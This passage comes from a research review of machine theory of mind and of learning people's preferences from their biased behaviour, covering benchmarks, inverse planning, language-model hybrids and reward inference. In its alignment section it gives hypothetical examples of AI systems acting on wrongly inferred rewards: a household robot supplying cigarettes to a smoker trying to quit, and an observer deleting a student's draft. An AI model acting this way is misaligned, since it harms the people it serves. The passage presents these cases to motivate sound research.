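| Method | Familiar people, half the path | Familiar people, whole path | New people, half the path | New people, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited place | 13% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
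| Network trained only on destinations | 26% | 41% | 28% | 42% |
| Network also trained on beliefs and preferences, but not forced to use its estimates of them | 28% | 44% | 29% | 45% |
| Network that has to use its estimates | 34% | 52% | 38% | 56% |
| Inverse planning | 34% | 94% | 40% | 94% |

The network predicted better when it used explicit estimates of beliefs and preferences. But inverse planning, which did not estimate beliefs, did as well or better because the researchers gave it a good description of how the pedestrians moved. It combined this description with how often each pedestrian had visited each place.

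Beliefs mattered little for this task, since a version of the network without the part that estimates them predicted destinations about equally well on the main tests. The belief estimates were also poor. They were right for 76% of places, but always answering "open" would have been right for at least 79%, because no pedestrian thought more than five of the 24 places were closed. The network did find some of the places that pedestrians believed were closed, which it could not have done by always answering "open".

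Doering and colleagues then changed the network's estimates directly. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a desire for one kind of place, the predicted probability of going to that kind of place rose by an average of 34 percentage points for familiar pedestrians. When they changed the pedestrian's estimated belief about the destination from open to closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because the simulated pedestrians never head for a place they think is closed. For familiar pedestrians, the evidence for even this small effect became borderline when the researchers accounted for many trips coming from the same pedestrian.

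In a stricter test, they made the same changes in the simulator and used it to generate a new destination. The network's top-ranked destination matched the simulator's in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the conditions. The simulator's destination was among the network's top five in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with 21% for five places picked at random. The network therefore has a separate part for beliefs, as the causal model requires, but it learned much less about how beliefs affect behavior than about how desires do.

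The researchers supplied the causal model, so the experiment does not show that a machine could discover it from behaviour. For real people, they suggest using events such as a service disruption announced some time after it starts. If someone's route changes only after the announcement, a change of belief explains this better than a change of taste. Ruth's map would work in the same way.

Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a problem that the pedestrians also illustrate: sometimes a machine gains nothing by working out what people believe. One American research programme built AI coaches for search and rescue teams, but participants could do well without much social interaction, which made the coaches' theory of mind largely redundant. Gurney's causal model is meant to tell a machine when to reason about an opponent's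 mind. It should do so if the total of three quantities passes a threshold:

- how differently informed the two sides are
- how hard it is for the machine to work out the best move by analysis alone
- how far the machine's own sophistication differs from what it thinks the opponent's is

Nobody has tested this model yet. Gurney leaves several of its equations unspecified and plans simulations to fill them in. The rule also does not quite match the theory behind it. Gurney argues that if both sides have the same information, there is nothing for theory of mind to work out, but because the rule adds the three quantities together, a hard problem could pass the threshold even then. Gurney notes that multiplying by the difference in information would prevent this, and leaves the choice to future experiments.

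Gurney's third quantity is the machine's sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's sophistication. Gurney treats a result of 1 as a sign that the estimate is accurate, but it means only that the machine rates the opponent as its equal. A strong chess program that correctly rates a beginner as weak would get a result far above 1, and under Gurney's rule this accurate rating would be a reason to think harder about the beginner's mind.

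## Tests of artificial observers

The inverse planner that predicted the simulated pedestrians' destinations had a good description of how they moved, but nobody can completely describe how real people behave. An engineer can still write a rough description and have a machine use it to infer goals from actions, or have the machine learn from examples what agents tend to do. Several experiments compare these two approaches, and some recent systems combine them.

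### A network that learns about agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an artificial observer called ToMnet that contains no planning model and no Bayes' rule. It consists of three neural networks, which the researchers trained together:

- The character net reads records of what an agent did in the past and condenses them into a short list of numbers.
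- The mental state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction net combines both lists with the current situation and predicts the agent's next action, which object it will take and where it will spend its time.

The researchers trained ToMnet on many different agents so that it could learn what agents generally do and how to quickly identify what is different about a new one. In one experiment, the agents moved around grids of 121 squares that contained walls and four objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects and planned perfectly. A fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every step, so they usually took the nearest object.

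ToMnet could often distinguish the two kinds after a single journey. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take whatever was nearest next time. An inverse planner would draw similar conclusions from its equation for rewards and costs, but ToMnet had no such equation.

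Rabinowitz and colleagues also designed a false-belief test. An agent that could see only the squares around it had to visit a star before going back for its favourite object. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. If this happened out of its sight, the agent headed back to where it had last seen its favourite. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swap, but still predicted that the agent would go back. If the swap happened in view of the agent, ToMnet predicted that the agent would change course. When agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet estimated each one's range from its past behaviour.

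ToMnet passed even when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an observer can learn to allow for false beliefs just by watching competent agents that can't see everything. However, ToMnet might have learned only that nearby objects affect an agent's next step more than distant ones. With this rule, it could often give the right answer without representing any belief, much as young children can pass the two-box test for the wrong reason. ToMnet also predicted that distant swaps would affect agents slightly, which fits a rule about distance better than a clear representation of what each agent could see.

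A later version of ToMnet predicted the agents' beliefs directly. The researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet on these reports. They doubt this method will scale, because people rarely supply such reports and nobody could predict a person's beliefs about everything.

*Knowing me, knowing you* (Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues, 2020) cites Jara-Ettinger's observation that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The 32 million examples were for ToMnet's whole training, not for each new agent it observed. Infants may also be born with assumptions that ToMnet had to learn from scratch. If so, the comparison supports building some of those assumptions into a machine, although it doesn't show which ones.

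### Predicting another driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, measured how useful such assumptions are to a robot car. The robot drives in the middle of three lanes, and trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver approaches from behind. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who will make room, rather than waiting for the human to pass.

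One version of the robot used IRL to infer the human's rewards, such as making progress and keeping away from other cars. A second used a neural network to predict the human's actions, without assuming that the human wanted anything. A third was model-free, meaning it learned what to do by trial and error without predicting the human. At first, the simulated human fitted the IRL method's assumptions exactly.

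| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | The human reacting to a car at constant speed | Merges in front from the start and improves with data |
| Neural network | The same | Lets the human pass and does not improve |
| Neural network | The robot's own driving | Lets the human pass and does not improve |
| Neural network | The robot's own driving, plus examples of the best possible driving | Catches up, but needs about ten times as much data |
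| Model-free | The robot's own driving | Needs several orders of magnitude more data and still does worse |

Before the comparison, the researchers trained both the reward model and the neural network on a human driving alone. The reward model included a penalty for getting too close to another car, so it predicted that the human would slow down if the robot cut in. The network's training data contained no reactions to other cars, and it predicted almost no reaction. The robot using the network therefore always waited, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the prediction.

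Swamy and colleagues then changed the human so that the assumptions were wrong. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. Reward inference did better at first in every case. With enough data, the neural network caught up in most cases but never surpassed it. When the researchers trained both models on the original human and tested them on the altered ones, reward inference usually handled the change better.

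However, reward inference did well partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. Because the robot planned only a short distance ahead, it would not have merged if the prediction had been correct, even though merging turned out better later. Swamy and colleagues expect that a neural network with enough data of the right kind will usually outperform reward inference eventually. Their results, which come from tests without human drivers, therefore support reward inference most strongly when data are scarce or come from other situations.

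### Tests borrowed from infants

In 2021, two groups turned experiments on infants into benchmarks, standard tests for comparing machines. In both, a machine watches an agent behave in a consistent way and then sees two endings, one expected and one surprising. The machine gets the pair right if it rates the surprising ending as less likely, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, used recordings of simple shapes moving around a grid. They trained three neural networks, all partly inspired by ToMnet, on thousands of simpler episodes. They did not test standard IRL methods, because these need to try out actions in the environment, which recordings do not allow. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested an inverse planner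 that does not need to try out actions. It infers each agent's favourite object and value of *β*, and carries both over from one episode to the next.

| What the machine has to expect | Neural networks | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps its favourite object | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| Another agent may have a different favourite | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| An agent may settle for another object if its favourite is out of reach | 74–82% | 99.7% |
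| An agent moves efficiently, unless it has been inefficient before | 83–89% | 96.0% |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier is in its way | 67–80% | 98.5% |

The networks were good at finding the shortest path, but two of the three usually predicted that an agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third learned where the agent's favourite object had been instead of which object it was, so it did worse than guessing when the objects changed places.

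Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the planner the exact position of everything on the grid and the rules for keys and locks. They also included a step that removes unreachable objects from an agent's options, which is what one of the tasks tests. They built the model after BIB was public, so its scores show that these assumptions are enough to solve the tasks, but not that a machine could find them by itself.

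Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, tested more varied situations, with three-dimensional animations of agents that jump over walls, climb ramps and cross bridges. They compared an inverse planner that could simulate physics with an extended version of ToMnet. The main difference appeared when the test was unlike the training:

| Training | Extended ToMnet | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
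| On every kind of trial | 90% | 96% |
| On the same scenario, but not this kind of trial | 65% | 94% |
| On other scenarios only | 71% | 94% |

A single adult got 91% of the pairs right. The network came close to that score on familiar trials, partly by using shortcuts. In some trials, the agent always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, so the network could predict its direction without inferring what it preferred. In one test, the network had never trained on trials where an agent might walk straight through a solid wall, and in 95% of pairs it failed to rate this as the more surprising ending.

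The planner made mistakes too. It sometimes predicted that an agent would walk around a low wall when the agent jumped over it, because the planner had learned the wrong cost for jumping. Shu and colleagues also gave both systems the true positions of the objects, and they note that a machine in the real world may not have an accurate three-dimensional reconstruction or a model of the physics. Neither benchmark tests false beliefs, so the benchmarks compare the two approaches only on what Premack and Woodruff would have called purpose.

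### Language models that supply the hypotheses

The networks in these tests had no knowledge of the world before training. A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which includes many descriptions of people doing things for reasons. It can suggest why Dana is not at the café without a researcher first listing the possible reasons. Hybrid systems use a language model to suggest reasons and Bayesian inverse planning to choose between them.

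Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe a hybrid called LAIP. It works in four steps:

1. The language model lists hypotheses about what the person wants and gives each a prior probability.
2. It considers what the person can see and do at this point.
3. For each hypothesis separately, it estimates how likely the person would be to take each possible action.
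4. Once the person has acted, the program applies Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.

One test of LAIP used a version of the food-truck scenes. Someone passes an open Chinese restaurant to look at a Japanese one, finds it closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food. The person probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second best. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model, LAIP gave this explanation a 48% probability among 20 hypotheses. GPT-4o alone gave it 1%, or 12% when instructed to reason step by step. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the person liked Chinese food best, because the person ended up eating it.

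Across ten such routes, LAIP's answers with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The researchers had no human answers for this task, so the result shows that LAIP carries out the intended calculation but not whether it agrees with people.

They also used MMToM-QA, a benchmark in which someone looks for things in an apartment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the person's goal.

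| Type of question | People | GPT-4 alone | LAIP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person has a true belief | 85.8 | 48.0 | 78.4 |
| The person has a false belief | 76.7 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| The person has updated a belief | 65.0 | 2.7 | 80.4 |
| Given future actions | 68.3 | 42.7 | 64.3 |
| All | 74.0 | 34.0 | 67.5 |

LAIP doubled GPT-4's overall score, but most of the gain came from questions about updated beliefs, where GPT-4 alone did far worse than guessing. On questions about false beliefs, the classic test of theory of mind, LAIP raised the score by only four percentage points, leaving it 30 points below people's. An earlier hybrid that used GPT-J, a much smaller language model, scored 68.0% on these questions and 61.7% overall.

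In LAIP, a researcher still decides which mental states to consider. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated this decision as well. A language model reads the story, proposes which mental states matter, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program then combines these estimates with Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, it tries adding another mental state or looking further back in the story. It compares the possible models by this score:

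*score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental states in the model)*

The uncertainty is the entropy of the posterior probabilities, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The parameter *α* sets the penalty for making the model more complicated. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM achieved the best results of any method so far on several benchmarks.

The score rewards confidence, which can differ from accuracy. When Dana walked past the near café, Ruth became less sure of Dana's tastes after considering that Dana might think it was shut. The entropy of Ruth's answer rose from 1.27 to 1.46 bits. AutoToM would therefore leave out Dana's beliefs, unless the language model had included them in its first proposal. It would keep the more confident answer, which ignores the possibility that Dana thought the café was shut.

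Hybrids also change where the behavioural model comes from. In standard inverse planning, researchers write down an assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, which others can inspect and criticise. In a hybrid, the language model estimates how likely someone with a given desire is to act in a certain way. These estimates can allow for habits, manners and job roles that no researcher thought to include, but they still contain normative assumptions about what people want and how sensibly they pursue it, and these are much harder to find. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may also propose stereotyped hypotheses.

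### What the structure adds to a better model

As language models improve, they may be able to do more of this reasoning by themselves. Gelpí and colleagues tested this by having the language model do the final Bayesian step instead of the program. GPT-4o did about equally well either way, but two smaller models, Mixtral and Gemma 2, did significantly worse when they did the step themselves. The exact arithmetic therefore matters less for a stronger model. But even GPT-4o had to be told to follow LAIP's steps. With those instructions, its answers correlated significantly with the ideal observer's, even when it went through all the steps in a single response. When the researchers asked it only to think step by step, the correlation was not significant.

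*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests a much lighter kind of structure, a short if-then rule that a language model has to write before it predicts what a character will do. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte. While she is busy, a coworker who hasn't heard the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. A good rule would be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

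They trained small open models on four benchmarks of such stories, either by showing them correct outputs to copy or by rewarding them for correct answers (reinforcement learning). The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training | Without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 52.4% |
| Copying correct outputs | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.0%, with free-form reasoning | 74.2% |

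Models did better when they wrote rules and learned from whether their answers were right, but worse when they copied someone else's rules. The advantage of writing rules over free-form reasoning also depended on the task. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, it was one percentage point on the benchmark that includes Noor's story and 12 points on HiToM, which asks what one character thinks another thinks.

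The rules look like explanations, but Oh and colleagues did not check whether they were true or whether the models used them. The training rewarded any output in the right format that contained the word "if" and led to a correct answer. The models might have improved only because they wrote shorter and more orderly notes. In LAIP, by contrast, the final probabilities follow from the estimates for each hypothesis, so a person can see which estimate decided the answer, though it is still unclear how the language model produced that estimate.

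Most evidence on whether language models can do without such help is out of date. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports that most researchers are sceptical that these models have a theory of mind. One reason is Tomer Ullman's 2023 finding that trivial changes to a familiar false-belief story could make them fail. A model that had learned the usual answer to the usual story would fail this way, but so might one that reasons badly under unfamiliar conditions.

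The scores above come from GPT-4, GPT-4o and smaller models. Even *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which compares models that reason before answering with models that do not, uses systems such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so low scores from earlier models are not good evidence of what the newer ones can't do. Explicit structure made older models more accurate. It may help newer models much less with simple stories, and there is no comparable measurement of how much it helps them with harder stories.

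### From an answer to an action

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show that a machine uses what it has inferred. Oh and colleagues recount that Gu and others found in 2026 that language models could correctly answer direct questions about what a character believes, but struggled to predict or judge what the character would do. For example, a model might correctly say that Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, but still predict that she will replace the almond milk.

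Predicting Noor's action is still easier than helping her. To help, a machine behind the counter would have to notice the swap, realise without being asked that Noor's belief matters, and tell her before she serves the drink. In a question-answering test, the question already indicates which person and belief matter, and the machine can't ask Noor anything, wait for more evidence or change what she does next.

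Most of these tests also score only the answer that the machine ranks first. A machine that is 51% sure that Dana prefers the far café gets the same mark as one that is 99% sure, even though at 51% it would usually do better to ask her before paying for a table there in advance. Scoring only actions can mislead too, since the robot car chose a good action because of a wrong prediction. To find out whether a machine understands people well enough to help them, researchers have to measure its inferences and its actions separately.

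Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, report that the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and benchmarks. For Bird, the core of theory of mind is working out how a particular person's traits carry over from one situation to another, and short stories about strangers hardly test this ability.

SAMI, a Georgia Institute of Technology program described in the same volume, shows how a wrong inference can affect people outside a test. The program reads students' introductions and suggests classmates they might like to meet. If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as her current home and suggest classmates there. Kim, Islam and Goel, who work on the program, say users often asked it to correct what it had recorded about them. They are developing a version that traces such a mistake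 to its source, corrects it and explains the correction to the student, but the student still has to notice the mistake first.

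## Experiments on learning preferences from fallible people

A student can easily check whether SAMI has recorded the right city. A machine's errors about what someone wants are harder to notice, because a wrong reward function can still predict that person's behaviour very well.

Such an error need not matter if the machine only imitates the person, as Skalse and Abate point out, but it does matter if the machine acts on what it has inferred. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. An observer who infers that she values smoking will correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow, but a household robot that maximised the reward it had inferred would keep her supplied with cigarettes.

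Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make machines pursue what people want, worry about this because an optimising machine does more than copy the behaviour it saw. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out that a small error in the inferred reward causes a large loss in some environments, and that nobody knows in advance where the machine will have to act. A machine that slightly overestimates a liking for doughnuts does little harm when it recommends one snack, but it could do much more if it planned all of Dana's meals.

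### How temptation reverses an inference

Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 7 to Dana and a doughnut is worth 4. The doughnut shop is four minutes from home, and the café is two minutes further along the same street. Dana discounts hyperbolically, like the gym member in the earlier example, so with *k* = 1 a reward *t* minutes away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its value. We ignore the effort of walking.

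| Where Dana is | Value of the doughnut now | Value of the café meal now |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 4/5 = 0.8 | 7/7 = 1.0 |
| Outside the doughnut shop | 4/1 = 4.0 | 7/3 = 2.3 |

Dana sets off for the café. Outside the doughnut shop, with *β* = 1, she gives in 84% of the time.

Ruth assumes that Dana is Boltzmann-rational and that a two-minute delay makes no difference to her. To explain the 84%, Ruth has to conclude that a doughnut is worth 1.7 more to Dana than the meal, when the meal is really worth 3 more. Suppose Ruth initially gives the truth a probability of 90% and the wrong conclusion 10%. The probability she gives the wrong conclusion rises to 66% after she sees Dana buy one doughnut, and to 97% after two. A different *β* would not help, because any positive *β* implies that the option Dana usually chooses is worth more to her.

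Calling the meal Dana's true preference assumes that what Dana wants at home should count for more than what Dana wants at the shop window. Most of the experiments below make a similar normative assumption. Someone who thinks pleasures like eating doughnuts matter most in life might reject it.

### Building in known biases

Evans and colleagues gave an observer a model that includes temptation. Each hypothesis specifies how much the actor likes each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, how strongly she discounts delayed rewards, and how random her choices are. It also specifies whether she discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether she foresees her own changes of mind. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to these hypotheses.

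In one test, a simulated actor took three walks. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and on the third the actor reached the vegetarian café by a longer route that avoided passing the doughnuts. Despite the two doughnut trips, the model gave a 59% probability that the actor preferred the café, because the detour makes most sense for someone who wants the café and expects to be tempted on the way. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as a random error.

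The probability was only 59% because random errors could also explain all three walks. It rose when the researchers gave very erratic actors a lower prior probability. A false belief can also explain the detour. If the longer route passes a closed noodle shop, the actor may have thought it was open, gone there for noodles, and settled for the café.

The researchers had no real actors, but they asked real people to judge the simulated ones:

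- In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen evidence that the actor preferred the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the actor gave in to temptation or avoided it.
- In the second, 31 people explained one walk and 40 explained another, without any background. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model gave the same three kinds of explanation its highest scores.
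- In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% concluded that the actor preferred the café.

The last result is weak evidence, because a majority of 27 out of 50 people could easily arise by chance. Its closeness to the model's 59% also means little, since the share of people who choose an answer is not the same as one observer's confidence in it. The first two experiments are better evidence that people consider temptation and false beliefs when they explain a choice. None of the three experiments could test whether the judges were right, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

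### Learning the biases from examples

Researchers can only build in the biases they know about, and choosing the wrong one can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who has only a model of temptation might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

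Their alternative was to learn how a person plans, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. In the first method, they trained the network on tasks where the demonstrator's rewards were known. They then kept the network fixed and, for each new task, adjusted the rewards until the network's policy matched what the demonstrator did.

The second method needed no known rewards. The researchers first trained the network to plan like a simulated optimal actor, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

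Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both a person's preferences and their biases from behavior without assumptions. Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks. The first method also relies on knowing the rewards in some tasks, and the second relies on the demonstrator being close to optimal.

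All twelve demonstrators were simulated. One was optimal, and five had different biases, such as giving in to temptation, seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating risk. The other six were noisy versions of these. The demonstrators moved around random grids of 196 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. The researchers used 8,000 demonstrations and repeated each test ten times. They scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred and measuring the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

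| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Noisy demonstrator who gives in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| The same, without the optimal starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% |

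Learning the planner helped on average, but for the tempted demonstrator it clearly helped only when the observer had demonstrations from tasks with known rewards. That method used 7,000 of these demonstrations. Ruth is unlikely to have 7,000 records of Dana's choices that also include what Dana truly wanted.

The last row shows that choosing a method by its predictions alone can favour the one that is worse at inferring preferences. Without the optimal starting point, the method inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour better. For the optimal demonstrator, it correctly predicted 72% of actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

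The network also planned inaccurately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also beat the first method for all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though its assumption of near-optimal behaviour was wrong for them. It did very badly for several noisy demonstrators, scoring below 10% for two of them. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

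A machine can score well in these grids just by finding the best square and staying there. Even a biased demonstrator often ends up on that square, so a machine that wrongly assumes the demonstrator is optimal can still learn where it is. A task that required the machine to weigh several rewards against each other would probably expose more mistakes.

### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong behavioural model matters when the observer uses exact Bayesian inference and so makes no errors of calculation. They modified the planning equation to produce different biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events.

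They also used only simulated people because, they explain, an experimenter cannot assign a real person a bias and has no independent record of what that person wants. To infer a volunteer's true rewards from behaviour or answers to questions, researchers would already have to know which biases affected the volunteer.

The main test used 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions each. When the simulated person had a systematic bias but the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, observing the person could leave the observer with a worse estimate of the rewards than its prior.

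This is possible because the researchers scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true rewards. It heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the doughnut example, Ruth starts out 90% sure of the truth, so her log loss is 0.1. After two doughnuts, she gives the truth a probability of only 3%, and her log loss rises to 3.6.

The observer did not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, knowing the right type of bias but not its strength was enough to do much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. In the doughnut example, suppose Ruth already knows that a doughnut is worth 4 to Dana and wants to infer the value of the café meal from the 84%. If she ignores temptation, she gets 2.3. If she assumes *k* = 0.5, half the true strength, she gets 4.7, which is still well below the true value of 7, but she correctly infers that Dana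 prefers the meal.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect planning

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one, if the observer has the right model of that person. They had expected the perfectly rational person to be the easiest to understand.

Suppose Dana never made random errors or gave in to temptation. She would walk past the doughnut shop whether a doughnut was worth 1 or 6 to her, because the café meal is worth 7, and Ruth could not tell which value was right. If Dana is open to temptation, she stops only if a doughnut is worth more than 2.3, the value of the meal from where she is standing. If Ruth knows how the temptation works, she can learn from one walk whether a doughnut is worth more than 2.3 to Dana.

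The researchers found the same effect in simulated driving. The observer had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had, including how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to try to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The last column converts the observer's log loss into the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the driver's true preferences. Guessing would give 25%.

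| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

In the random environments, with 30 observed steps, every type of bias except loss aversion had some strength at which it made inference better than perfect rationality did. But Chan and colleagues compared the most helpful strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. The results therefore show that a bias can help, but they don't show that real people's biases have a helpful strength. The observer also needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it, though a rough model is often enough to limit the damage.

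### Why the damage can be milder than the theorems suggest

Skalse and Abate proved that tiny errors in a behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues proved a similar result for actions that can take any value in a range, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. They showed that for any set of observed actions and any model, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones.

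The demonstrator in their proof has to be strange. Suppose the observer has seen a driver turn the wheel by 12.37 degrees. This driver is strongly drawn to exactly 12.37 degrees, but not to 12.36 or 12.38, and has a similar quirk at every other action the observer happened to record. Because the quirks are so narrow, the driver's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. There is no reason to expect a real person's biases to line up with the observer's data like this.

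Hong and colleagues then found a condition under which small errors stay small. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. When this condition holds for both the person and the model, they proved that

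*average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the person and the model*

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the rewards. The condition is plausible, but the researchers describe a simple navigation task where it can fail.

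Hong and colleagues applied this to an error in the discount factor, one of the errors Skalse and Abate found dangerous, and showed that the mismatch grows at most in proportion to the error. Both results can be true because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single answer, which excludes potential shaping. They also average over the data a person is likely to produce, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst case.

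The guarantee is still too loose to be reassuring by itself. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a mismatch of up to 500. By comparison, a model that predicts 50% for an option someone chooses 88% of the time has a mismatch of only 0.33.

The experiments provide more direct evidence. In three small grids, a simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. Other experiments used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game in which Reddy and colleagues found that players seem to underestimate gravity. The simulated pilots were wrong about their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, small mismatches coincided with small errors in the inferred reward.

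The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained one program to imitate them all. They then gave the observer a series of models ranging from a near-optimal pilot to this program. The error in the inferred reward shrank gradually as the models came closer to how people flew.

In each of these tests, the observer had to infer only one number, which was the value of the goal in the grids and the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander. The tests could therefore hardly include the strange reward functions behind the worst-case results. The study also combined the ten players into one average pilot, so it does not show how well the observer would have done with any one of them. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on their guarantee when its condition failed could get a disastrously wrong answer without knowing it.

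Hong and colleagues' results are compatible with the severe damage that Chan and colleagues found. Hong and colleagues started with an accurate model and gradually made it worse, whereas Chan and colleagues compared correct models with ones that ignored a strong bias. A slightly wrong discount factor may be harmless in practice, even though ignoring temptation is harmful.

### People who are still finding out what they like

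All the studies described so far assume that the actor's rewards are settled, and almost all assume that she already knows them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still discovering which films she enjoys. If she tries three westerns in her first week, she may only be finding out whether she likes them.

Their study is mathematical, with no real or simulated people. It compares two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss from choosing the wrong film shrinks towards zero. An observer can find the learner's favourite kind of film by always guessing the kind she watched last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

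But the observer may never learn anything else about her. Someone who always watches thrillers could like every kind of film equally, or like only thrillers. The researchers proved that no method can reliably tell these two cases apart, so a recommendation system would have no reliable basis for choosing a film when no thrillers were available.

The second kind of learner gradually settles into Boltzmann-rational choices and never stops making some random errors, from which an observer can infer the rest of her preferences. If she has watched 50 thrillers, 30 comedies and 20 westerns, and *β* = 1, the observer can estimate from the logarithms of these frequencies that a thriller is worth 0.5 more to her than a comedy and 0.9 more than a western. Her early experiments distort the estimate at first, but matter less as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the estimate's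 average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough, although the estimate is much less reliable for films she rarely chooses.

The observer has to know both *β* and that the person is settling into this pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people with limited reasoning ability may not settle into it.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built this variation into an IRL method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They tested it on data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The method trains several planners that share one reward function but plan different numbers of steps ahead. Another network sets how much weight each planner gets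 in each situation.

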